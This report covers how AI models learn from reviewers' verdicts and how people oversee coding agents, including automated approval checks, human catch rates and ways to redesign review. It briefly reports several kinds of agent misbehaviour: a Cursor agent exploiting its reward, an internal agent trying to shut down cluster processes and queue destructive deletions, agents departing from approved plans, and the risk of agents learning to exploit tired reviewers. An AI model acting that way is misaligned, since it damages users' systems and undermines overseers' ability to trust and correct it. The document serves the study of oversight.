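### Learning from a bare yes or no

Reviewers often leave no corrected text. A doctor may reject a draft letter and dictate a new one in another program, or approve the draft and move on. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a training method that needs only the output and a yes-or-no judgment of it. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

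The method gives every past output a value, v, using the same r(y) as before:

- Approved output: v = λ_D σ(β[r(y) − z₀])
- Rejected output: v = λ_U σ(β[z₀ − r(y)])

Training then minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for that kind of output (λ_D for a desirable one, λ_U for an undesirable one). The value v rises as an approved letter becomes more probable or a rejected letter becomes less probable. The reference point, z₀, measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point. If the model raises the probability of approved letters through a crude change that affects everything it writes, z₀ also rises and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what the approved letters have in common to make progress.

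The weights matter because one verdict is usually much more common than the other. In the hospital's March figures, doctors approved 950 drafts and rejected 50, so with equal weights the approvals would far outweigh the rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping λ_D times the number of approvals between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of rejections. If each approval has a weight of 1, each rejection then needs a weight between about 13 and 19. They add that a higher weight on rejections may work better where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones. Letters about medicines look like such a case.

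KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, even though it learns from single verdicts and DPO learns from pairs. On school mathematics problems, switching from DPO to KTO raised one model's score from 40.0% to 53.5%. Another model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved examples. Most of the data came from existing paired comparisons, which the researchers split into good and bad examples. Verdicts from people at work are probably messier.

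KTO offers some protection against noisy verdicts, because it gives little weight to examples whose verdicts conflict sharply with the model's implied reward, r(y). With β at 0.1, an approved letter whose r(y) is 50 below z₀ is weighted less than 3% as heavily as one at z₀. This helps if a doctor approved a garbled letter by mistake, but if she approved an unusual letter for a good reason, the model learns little from it. If she makes the more ordinary mistake of approving a fluent letter that omits a dose change, the letter is not down-weighted in this way, and KTO treats it as a good example.

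### Cursor's reward for code suggestions

A code editor can collect reviewers' decisions much faster than a hospital can. Cursor's editor includes Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains it on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

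Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose the team wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

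which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so showing it beats silence. At 10% the expected reward is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, and silence is better. The model never receives the 25% as an instruction. It gets there because training pushes it towards whatever earns the higher average reward. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

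The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Choosing t means judging how much people's attention is worth. At 25%, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. At 95%, which might suit a hospital better, one rejection cancels 19 acceptances. The threshold sets a rule for when the system may interrupt people, so it deserves the same scrutiny as any other governance mechanism.

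Cursor's threshold is also harder to change than an ordinary one, because it ends up inside the model's weights and moving it takes more training. Jain contrasts Cursor's method with a filter that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used in 2022. A small separate model scored each situation, apparently for the likelihood that the user would accept a suggestion, and the software showed nothing if the score was below 15%. An administrator can adjust such a filter in a minute.

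The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 25 of the old model's 100 suggestions (an invented rate), they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. Fewer interruptions are a real improvement, though a smaller one than the 28% figure alone might suggest.

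### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor can't keep training on last month's verdicts, for a reason that lies in the mathematics. Its method estimates which small change to the weights would raise the average reward most. For a situation s (the state of the user's code), an action a (a suggestion, or silence) and a reward R, that direction is the average of

∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)

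The first factor is the change in the weights that would make the action more probable. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction. But the average must weight each action by how often the current model takes it, and those frequencies change after an update. If the old model often suggested a certain shortcut and the new one hardly ever does, the old records contain many decisions about that shortcut and none about whatever replaced it.

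The company therefore has to put each new version in front of users to see how they respond. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain calls this unusual, since most suppliers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. Imitation, DPO and KTO can all learn from older records, which makes them more practical for an organisation that can't or shouldn't test unfinished models on the people it serves.

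### A new version every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor extended the approach from single suggestions to Composer, its coding agent, which can edit many files and run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version, and its software converts users' responses into rewards. Training adjusts all the model's weights. The new version then goes through automated tests, and the company deploys it if the results show no significant decline.

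These cycles supplement a much larger training process. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for the next Composer model runs on simulated coding sessions. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but its user is not, so live sessions supply real users' behavior.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The first two gains are modest, but they are better evidence than a click on "accept" because they reflect what people did after seeing the work.

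CursorBench is the best known of the tests before deployment. Cursor built it from its own engineers' coding sessions, and its tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. A typical solution changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, yet the typical instruction is only 390 characters long. In one task, the agent gets a short complaint that a program reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded, and must find the cause from the code and from server logs that also contain irrelevant warnings. Cursor checks whether the code works, and also scores the code's quality and the agent's efficiency and behaviour towards the user. The company updates the tasks as people's use of the product changes. But the tasks still come from one company's engineers, so the tests could miss a fault that mainly affects, say, hobbyists or hospital programmers.

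Users' behaviour may also shape models for quite different work. Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned partly from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between developers and agents. The company promotes it for software and also for finance and legal work, which programmers presumably don't have in mind when they correct a coding agent.

### What release review can mean at that speed

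A new version every five hours comes to about 34 a week. No committee could study each one the way the hospital's committee studies a new letter-writing model, and the cycle Jackson and colleagues describe includes no human vote before deployment.

People can still govern such a process, mostly by choosing the reward formula, the tests and how large a decline blocks a release. Cursor's engineers already do some of this, and have rewritten the reward after monitoring showed the agent exploiting it. Someone can also act as a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, rather than a gate, by watching complaints and usage figures after each deployment and ordering a rollback.

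Testing each version only against the one before it could miss a gradual decline. Suppose the tests allow a decline of 0.5%, because differences of that size are usually noise. If every version were 0.5% worse than the last, quality would fall by about 16% in a week and no version would fail. It would be safer to compare each candidate with a fixed reference version that people have examined thoroughly, and to require them to examine a new reference version every week or month. The approval would then lapse unless someone renewed it, like the hospital committee's thresholds.

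Whether updating a model every five hours is enough depends on what happens to its outputs. A programmer can inspect and undo an agent's edits, and a bad version may last only until the next update, but a mistaken letter about medicines may harm a patient within those five hours. Frequent updates would also make the doctor's job harder, because what she has learned about the model's usual mistakes might be out of date within hours.

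### Filtering edits before training

Cursor can tolerate noisy responses because it has so many. With only a few thousand edits, it makes more sense to check each one before training on it. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Airbnb. While a support worker talks to a customer, a language model writes short notes on the case, and the worker can correct them.

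Even without retraining, the software puts a corrected note into the prompt for the next note, so the model builds on the worker's version for the rest of the case. This already meets the demand that a reviewer's decision should change the next output, at least for that customer.

Retraining happens separately and more slowly. The company doesn't train on edits directly, because some only reflect a worker's taste or a peculiarity of the case. A language model checks every edited note for correctness and completeness, and people check a sample. If a note fails, a more powerful model rewrites it. A language model and human reviewers then compare the original with the final note, and the pair enters the training set only if the final note is clearly better. The company used 8,000 examples for one round of training with ORPO, a relative of DPO that combines imitation and preference learning and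 needs no copy of the original model.

The gain was small. On 1,200 past conversations, the average of the scores for completeness, truthfulness and conciseness rose from 0.879 to 0.885. Nearly all of the gain came from completeness, which rose from 0.824 to 0.842. An earlier round of training on 30,000 task-specific examples had raised the average much more, from 0.787 to 0.879. Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a language model did the scoring, so part of the gain may reflect qualities that such models tend to score highly. The study compared models trained with and without the edits, so it doesn't measure how much worse unfiltered edits would have been.

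Airbnb also found that support workers spent 3% less time on each case, and up to 9% less on complicated cases that passed through three or more workers. These figures compare pilot sites with sites that still received one summary at the end of a conversation, so they measure the value of getting notes during the conversation and provide little evidence about retraining on edits.

### Feedback that called for other repairs

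Retraining would have been the wrong response to much of the feedback on Hyperscribe, a clinical agent from the software company Canvas Medical. The agent turns a recording of a patient's visit into structured entries in the electronic health record (EHR), such as diagnoses or prescriptions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analyses 107 comments that clinicians sent between September and December 2025 and traces the company's responses.

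One clinician complained that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The agent works in stages and keeps a log of each, so the engineers could trace the error to a vague instruction about who was speaking. They rewrote the instruction to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-to-text supplier that told voices apart better. Such complaints then fell to two. Clinicians disagreed about how detailed a note should be, so the company let them add their own instructions. Others couldn't stop a recording they had paused, so the company redesigned the buttons. A few had misunderstood how the product worked and needed an explanation.

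Over the period, error reports fell from 78.6% of comments to 30.0%, and positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the figures describe the mix of comments that enthusiastic early users chose to send, not the share of notes with errors.

Canvas Medical has a better measure, a set of tests that each new version must pass before deployment. Twenty clinicians worked through 823 cases, nearly 90% of them from real visits, and wrote 1,646 scoring guides that set out what a good note for each case should contain. The work took 919 hours. Software can now apply the guides to any new version for about $3,600, so every release is tested against the clinicians' judgement without their having to meet again. If Canvas released versions as often as Cursor does, the tests would cost about $120,000 a week.

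The company tested seven versions in this way. The first four included changes to prompts and to how the agent detects instructions, and their median scores were between 83% and 84%. The fifth used newer language models from the suppliers, and the median rose to 94.7%. The last two, meant mainly to cut costs, stayed at about that level. Shah and colleagues conclude that better underlying models improved quality more than the changes to prompts and structure did.

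The feedback was still useful, since no scoring guide would have revealed the trouble with the pause button. But a hospital considering retraining its model on doctors' edits should probably test a newer general model on the same cases first.

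## Two responses to overloaded reviewers: automated approval and better-supported review

Reviews become less reliable as reviewers pay less attention, and few people can pay careful attention to a constant stream of requests. Academic critics of AI agents and the companies that sell these agents agree on this problem but disagree about the remedy. The companies would automate most approvals and keep people for decisions with serious consequences, while the critics would redesign the reviewer's work so that a person can do it well.

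### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before most of these steps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the main individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a second model checks the agent's actions in the user's place. The check is meant to block steps that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks a step, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the software returns to manual approval.

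In Baum and Laux's terms, the user stops being a gate and becomes a switch, since the work continues if she does nothing.

On October 22 Anthropic said that automatic approval would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now starts in this mode by default on every plan, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. In Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, Anthropic turns automatic approval on by default for individuals and teams but leaves it off for large organisations on Enterprise plans.

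Anthropic's case for automated approval starts from the fact that users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone proves little, since most requests probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let the agent run commands without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass approval entirely. Since mid-May, the automated check has blocked at least one step in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

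An automated check can also catch what a person has stopped watching for. In one long session inside Anthropic, an AI agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped the commands before they ran.

People still review the agent's work under automated approval. A team at Adobe uses auto mode to build and verify price and promotion pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished change instead of each step. Reviewing only the finished change works for a web page that stays a proposal until somebody accepts it, but not for an e-mail that the agent sends along the way.

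### The comparison of flagged sessions

The most relevant evidence from real use is a comparison of sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for something fully reversible on the user's own machine, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that the analysis could separate damage the agent caused on its own initiative from damage the user had requested.

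Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the software flags each kind. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones (both rates are invented), serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, a slightly lower rate for manual approval. Users also chose their own mode in those months, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. And if the safety software and the automated check tend to miss the same kinds of harm, the comparison would leave out those cases.

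Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models working for hours. Still, its other tests support the same conclusion, including an experiment in which the check caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. The check seems likely to be safer than a user who approves out of habit.

Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode is safer than a careful reviewer. When it first offered the mode in March, the company conceded in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the change is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and it still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on.

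That advice is sound but hard to follow, because the user has to recognise a high-stakes change in advance while working in a mode designed to let her look away. Relins and Birks raised the same difficulty about police summaries. Anthropic has partly addressed it by listing some actions that the check should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. To carry out one of those actions, a user must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

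### Amazon's case for fewer approvals

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* recounts his comparison with an emergency room nurse, who responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms her discipline slips, and eventually she misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to decline in the same way, doing a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and quite soon a poor one.

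Overloaded reviewers can be sent fewer unnecessary approval requests rather than removed from the process, and Amazon's proposal is closer to this approach. Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* explains that the company would keep human approval for the moments that absolutely need it. An agent that sorts documents could work fairly freely, while one that can delete databases or move money would face much stricter limits.

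Brandwine replaces constant approval with "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, the employee who deployed the agent is responsible, even though nobody approved the script. This is fairer than blaming whoever clicked "approve" two hundred times that day, if the employee chose the agent's permissions. If the company chose them, the employee is much like Elish's "moral crumple zone".

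In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says a person should still make the final decision when an agent tries to change valuable live data, start a financial transaction or send out sensitive information. AWS argues that requiring approval for everything else would shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail".

The organisation can then give agents more freedom, one type of operation at a time. It records what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened. If the record stays good, the organisation can replace prior approval with review afterwards, and later drop routine review for that type of operation. It should be ready to bring reviewers back, and a few limits would be permanent because the consequences of crossing them are unacceptable.

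Under this approach, tired reviewers make an agent look more trustworthy. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which ten are wrong. A tired reviewer rejects one of the ten and approves everything else, so the record shows 99.9% agreement with the agent. If an attentive reviewer had rejected all ten, the figure would have been 99%. AWS rightly asks for the actual outcome as well as the reviewer's verdict, but this safeguard works only if somebody traces the nine bad payments back to the agent before the organisation relaxes the rule.

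AWS also differs from Anthropic on what should replace the human. In Claude Code, a model judges the actions it reviews. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* tells customers to use fixed rules to decide how much review an action needs, with a model's assessment only as an extra input checked against those rules. As a starting point, an agent may read data without approval, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and riskier steps, such as deleting data, need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. A reviewer may grant standing permission only for a narrowly defined routine operation, and the organisation must be able to revoke it. Many of the standing rules that Claude Code users wrote for themselves would not meet those conditions.

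Tighter permissions remove the need for some approvals. If an agent has no means of deleting a database, nobody has to review a request to delete one. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argued in November 2026 that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person using it, and often far fewer (Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*).

Although Amazon is the company most openly sceptical of human approval, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a failure that cost it orders and revenue. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the failure involved advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Adding the reviews fits the policy of bringing people back when the evidence warrants it.

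### Six ways to redesign the reviewer's work

Mitchell and colleagues start from the same fatigue but blame the design of the job. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called the irony of automation, that the more a system does by itself, the less practised and informed its operator is when it fails. They go further and argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

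If they are right, keeping people only for the hard cases has a hidden drawback. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, when the agent is behaving most oddly. The user then has to make decisions about a session she may not have looked at for an hour. She probably understands the situation less well than usual, although she needs to understand it better.

Mitchell and colleagues propose about two dozen changes, some for companies that build agents and others for organisations that use them. Six of these changes are representative of the full set.

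**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** The reviewer records her own view first, so that the AI's answer can't anchor it. The hospital's doctor might note "stopped the blood thinner, blood test Monday" before the draft letter appears. This takes a few seconds and leaves a record that auditors can compare with her verdict on the letter. The method suits a reviewer who already knows the case, but it is less useful to someone watching an agent run its 140th command, who has no independent view of what that command should be.

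The agent can finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes for review together. A programmer who approves forty small edits one by one may never notice that together they remove a security check, but she has a fair chance of noticing when she sees them side by side. This method only works if the changes can wait or be undone, so it doesn't suit payments or sent messages. For consequential actions, an organisation might add a second reviewer.

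With **planted errors**, the organisation inserts known mistakes into the agent's output and counts how many the reviewer catches. If she misses them, she takes a break, moves to other work or gets more training. In the hospital's earlier loop, a low rejection rate could mean either good letters or inattentive doctors, and planted errors would help distinguish the two. But one reviewer's results are imprecise. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the figures are more useful for assessing a department than for judging one doctor. The software must also hold back any planted mistake that she approves.

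In a rotation, reviewers alternate between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without the AI. For long or high-stakes work, several people share the oversight in shifts. Each handover takes time because the next person has to learn what the agent has done so far.

One way to support reviewers is to have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they can still recognise a good result. If a doctor who reviews AI-drafted letters writes one in ten herself, she gives up a tenth of the time that the system saves her, which seems a small loss. The practice takes more time where people have largely stopped doing the task unaided, because they are slow at first and someone has to check their work.

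Review can be made more reliable by separating reviewers from those who gain by approval, since someone who benefits from an approval has a reason not to look too hard. A programmer who wants to finish a feature today is a poor judge of whether her agent's shortcut is safe. Users of coding agents are nearly always in this position, but giving each of them an independent reviewer would remove much of the agent's appeal. The person with the least to gain may also know the least about the case, as when a doctor checks a letter for a patient they have never met. Dropping targets that reward people for the volume they approve is more practical, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend it.

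Mitchell and colleagues drew all six ideas from earlier research on automation, psychology and the design of computer interfaces. Some of that research is experimental, such as the 1996 study they cite for rotation, which examined how dividing tasks between people and machines affects monitoring. Planted errors have long been used in airport security, where software adds images of fake weapons to some X-ray scans. But Mitchell and colleagues ran no tests of their own and give no results for any of the six with today's agents, so for now these are plausible proposals with support from other settings.

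They label two other mechanisms as their own inventions, both for detecting that a reviewer is tiring. One tracks whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise, on the view that a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other tracks whether the agent's style changes as she tires, for instance by shifting to confident summaries that are easy to skim. It is meant to catch an agent that has learned to exploit tired reviewers, which could happen if developers train models on those reviewers' approvals.

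### The admitted costs and the replies to critics

Software that measures attention by timing each verdict, or by counting how often a doctor disagrees with the model, is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A manager could reuse the data to judge the doctor's performance. They also expect Goodhart's law to apply, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If the hospital treats very fast approvals as a warning sign, a busy doctor can leave each letter open for a minute while she does something else. Mitchell and colleagues do not resolve how to balance these risks against the benefits.

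Users may also dislike agents that add pauses and questions. Mitchell and colleagues point to initial evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely too much on the AI to systems that discourage it. A company whose agent adds these steps could lose customers to one whose agent doesn't, so developers have little reason to add them first.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that the mental effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but the evidence that oversight does lasting damage is thin. It includes users' own accounts and a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with AI, a very different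 task from approving commands.

Other critics expect clearer explanations and better logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own proposals are tools. But they argue that an explanation helps only a reviewer with the energy to examine it, and can make her trust a wrong answer more. They add that no screen design can make up for a working day that is too long. Their argument is convincing, and it also applies to AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning, sources and likely consequences. A reviewer can use that information if she makes five decisions a day, but not if she makes two hundred.

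The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that laws require oversight now. They add that users with conflicting needs would still see failures in a system flexible enough to serve them all.

Anthropic's figures raise a different objection, which is that an automated check already does better than the typical reviewer, whatever she might achieve under ideal conditions. Mitchell and colleagues do recommend automatic verification of anything that needs no judgement, and suggest that "guardian agents" could watch for signs that oversight is weakening. But they don't compare a well-supported reviewer with a good automated check, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much an organisation should pay for the support.

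### Whether attention is affordable

Human oversight is already the largest running cost of some agents. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts it at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for computing. This is a consultancy's figure for one kind of work, but it may explain why the companies favour automation. If oversight makes up 72% of the cost, adding a quarter to reviewers' hours for breaks, rotation and practice would raise the total by 18%, while halving their hours would lower it by 36%.

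The proposals for better-supported review are practical mainly when automation has already removed most of the requests. A programmer who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 daily requests loses 100 minutes a day, and 30 seconds is rarely enough to understand a complicated command. If tighter permissions and an automated check reduced the number to five, she could spend six minutes on each and still save 70 minutes.

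Some evidence suggests that people think harder about fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests, but Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Many of those rejections may be about taste or a misunderstood task rather than safety, but users who reject so many plans are evidently reading them.

An organisation still has to find out whether the remaining approvals do any good. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should state what risk each human checkpoint is meant to reduce and gather evidence on whether it does. A checkpoint where people rarely step in may still be necessary for accountability, or its reviewers may not be checking the outputs at all. Planted errors are one of the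 few ways to find out which is true. So even a company that automates most approvals needs at least one of the methods that Mitchell and colleagues propose.

### Who reviews the automated reviewer

A tired reviewer's mistakes affect the cases she handles, and her colleagues will probably make different ones. An automated check that misjudges some kind of action can make the same mistake every time, for every customer, but its developer can also correct it for everyone at once, which training can't do for human reviewers. Whether automation is the better choice depends on how quickly someone notices such a mistake.

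At present, Anthropic, the seller, is responsible for noticing many of the problems with the check. It commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to spend two weeks testing the check with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were deliberately difficult and that 7% is not the miss rate in real use. This test is better than no outside test, but the seller commissioned it, and the result describes the check as it stood at the time.

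If one company supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls, its customers still need a way to test for themselves whether the controls work. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, makes this point about Amazon in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

IT Brew's *AI agents in the tech stack need a diversity of management tactics* reports that on December 1, 2026, AWS launched Greenlight, a tool that uses mathematical proofs to predict what an agent's decisions could lead to. A proof can show that an agent will never break a certain rule, which no amount of sampling can do, but it can't show that the rule is a good one. Proving that every letter contained at least 80% of the doctor's instructions would not have helped the hospital's patients, because the mistake was setting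 the threshold at 80%.

Somebody has to judge the rule itself, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* assigns that work to the systemic and compliance layers of its framework. Automatic approval removes people from most of the real-time layer, so more of the oversight has to happen in the other two. The hospital's committee could give an automated check the same kind of expiring approval as its other rules, and end that approval early if the version changed. Staff could examine a random sample of the actions the check allowed, and plant some bad actions to see whether the check stops them.

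The committee would have only nominal control if the supplier updated the check without notice, or if nobody at the hospital could read the logs. If the committee tried to read every log entry, it would become overloaded, as the reviewers were. It could manage a sample of fifty actions a week, with time to investigate the unusual ones.

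## How often reviewers catch errors

Human review prevents harm only if reviewers notice errors. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs or actions that they reject or correct. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, the other 20 go out as false approvals. If they catch only 13.6%, as people did in one experiment with an AI coding agent, about 43 go out.

Organisations rarely know their catch rate, because nobody has labelled the bad drafts in advance. They usually know their approval rate, which is easy to count but is a poor measure of review quality. In every row below, reviewers approve 97% of 1,000 outputs, the same rate at which Claude Code users approve permission requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that reviewers never reject good work.

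| Bad outputs among the 1,000 | Catch rate | Approval rate | Bad outputs released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 50 | 60% | 97% | 20 |
| 200 | 15% | 97% | 170 |

Reviewers reject some good work, so the catch rate (the share of bad outputs a reviewer rejects) isn't enough to judge her by. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error and be useless. A better measure is the catch rate minus the share of good outputs she rejects. If she rejects 3% of each, the difference is zero, and she does no better than rejecting outputs at random.

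A long run of approvals doesn't show that a user trusts the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

To measure a catch rate, somebody has to know which outputs are bad. Researchers usually solve this problem by planting the errors themselves.

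### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic used this method in its 2026 test of Claude Code's automated check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built workspace. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

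The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The margin of error on the testers' figure is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions favour fast thinking, and people don't easily switch in the middle of a task. To catch a dangerous command at the 51st request, a reviewer has to make that switch even though the request appears in the same box as the previous fifty.

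Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between groups of testers. Unless the vendor chose at random when the command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who always clicked fastest.

The setting was artificial in ways that could push the result in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose and no employer to answer to. A developer whose customers' data is at risk would probably look harder at a command that deletes it. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. Anthropic also sells the automated check and reported how many dangerous commands it blocked in this experiment but not how many harmless ones, so a check that blocked nearly everything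 would also have scored well.

These are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to other workplaces, but weaker reasons to doubt that the check did better than the testers. A personal stake in the outcome would have had to raise the testers' catch rate more than sixfold to match the check's.

In the same data, the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the check allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A second reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first, but testers caught only about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Those commands seem to have been harder for people too.

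### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. These rates don't measure what share of errors users catch, or how much more carefully they read plans, because a rejection rate also depends on how much there is to object to.

Plans probably contain more to object to than commands do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in to stop a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the first two kinds of problem, and often the third, before any work begins, so some of the gap would remain even if people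 read plans and commands with equal care.

Frequency could explain another part. People see plans only occasionally but see dozens of commands, so they have less chance to form a habit of approving plans. This fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, but not the low starting point, because a tester who has answered only a few requests has had little time to form a habit.

A lack of information would better explain that low starting point. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives reviewers the least information. Plans and previews of file changes give them the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.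 Even a careful user can't tell from the command what that code does.

Reviewers who read an agent's plan carefully still need to check its actions, because the agent can depart from the plan. When it does, the only warning may be a single-line command. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

### What the approval request shows

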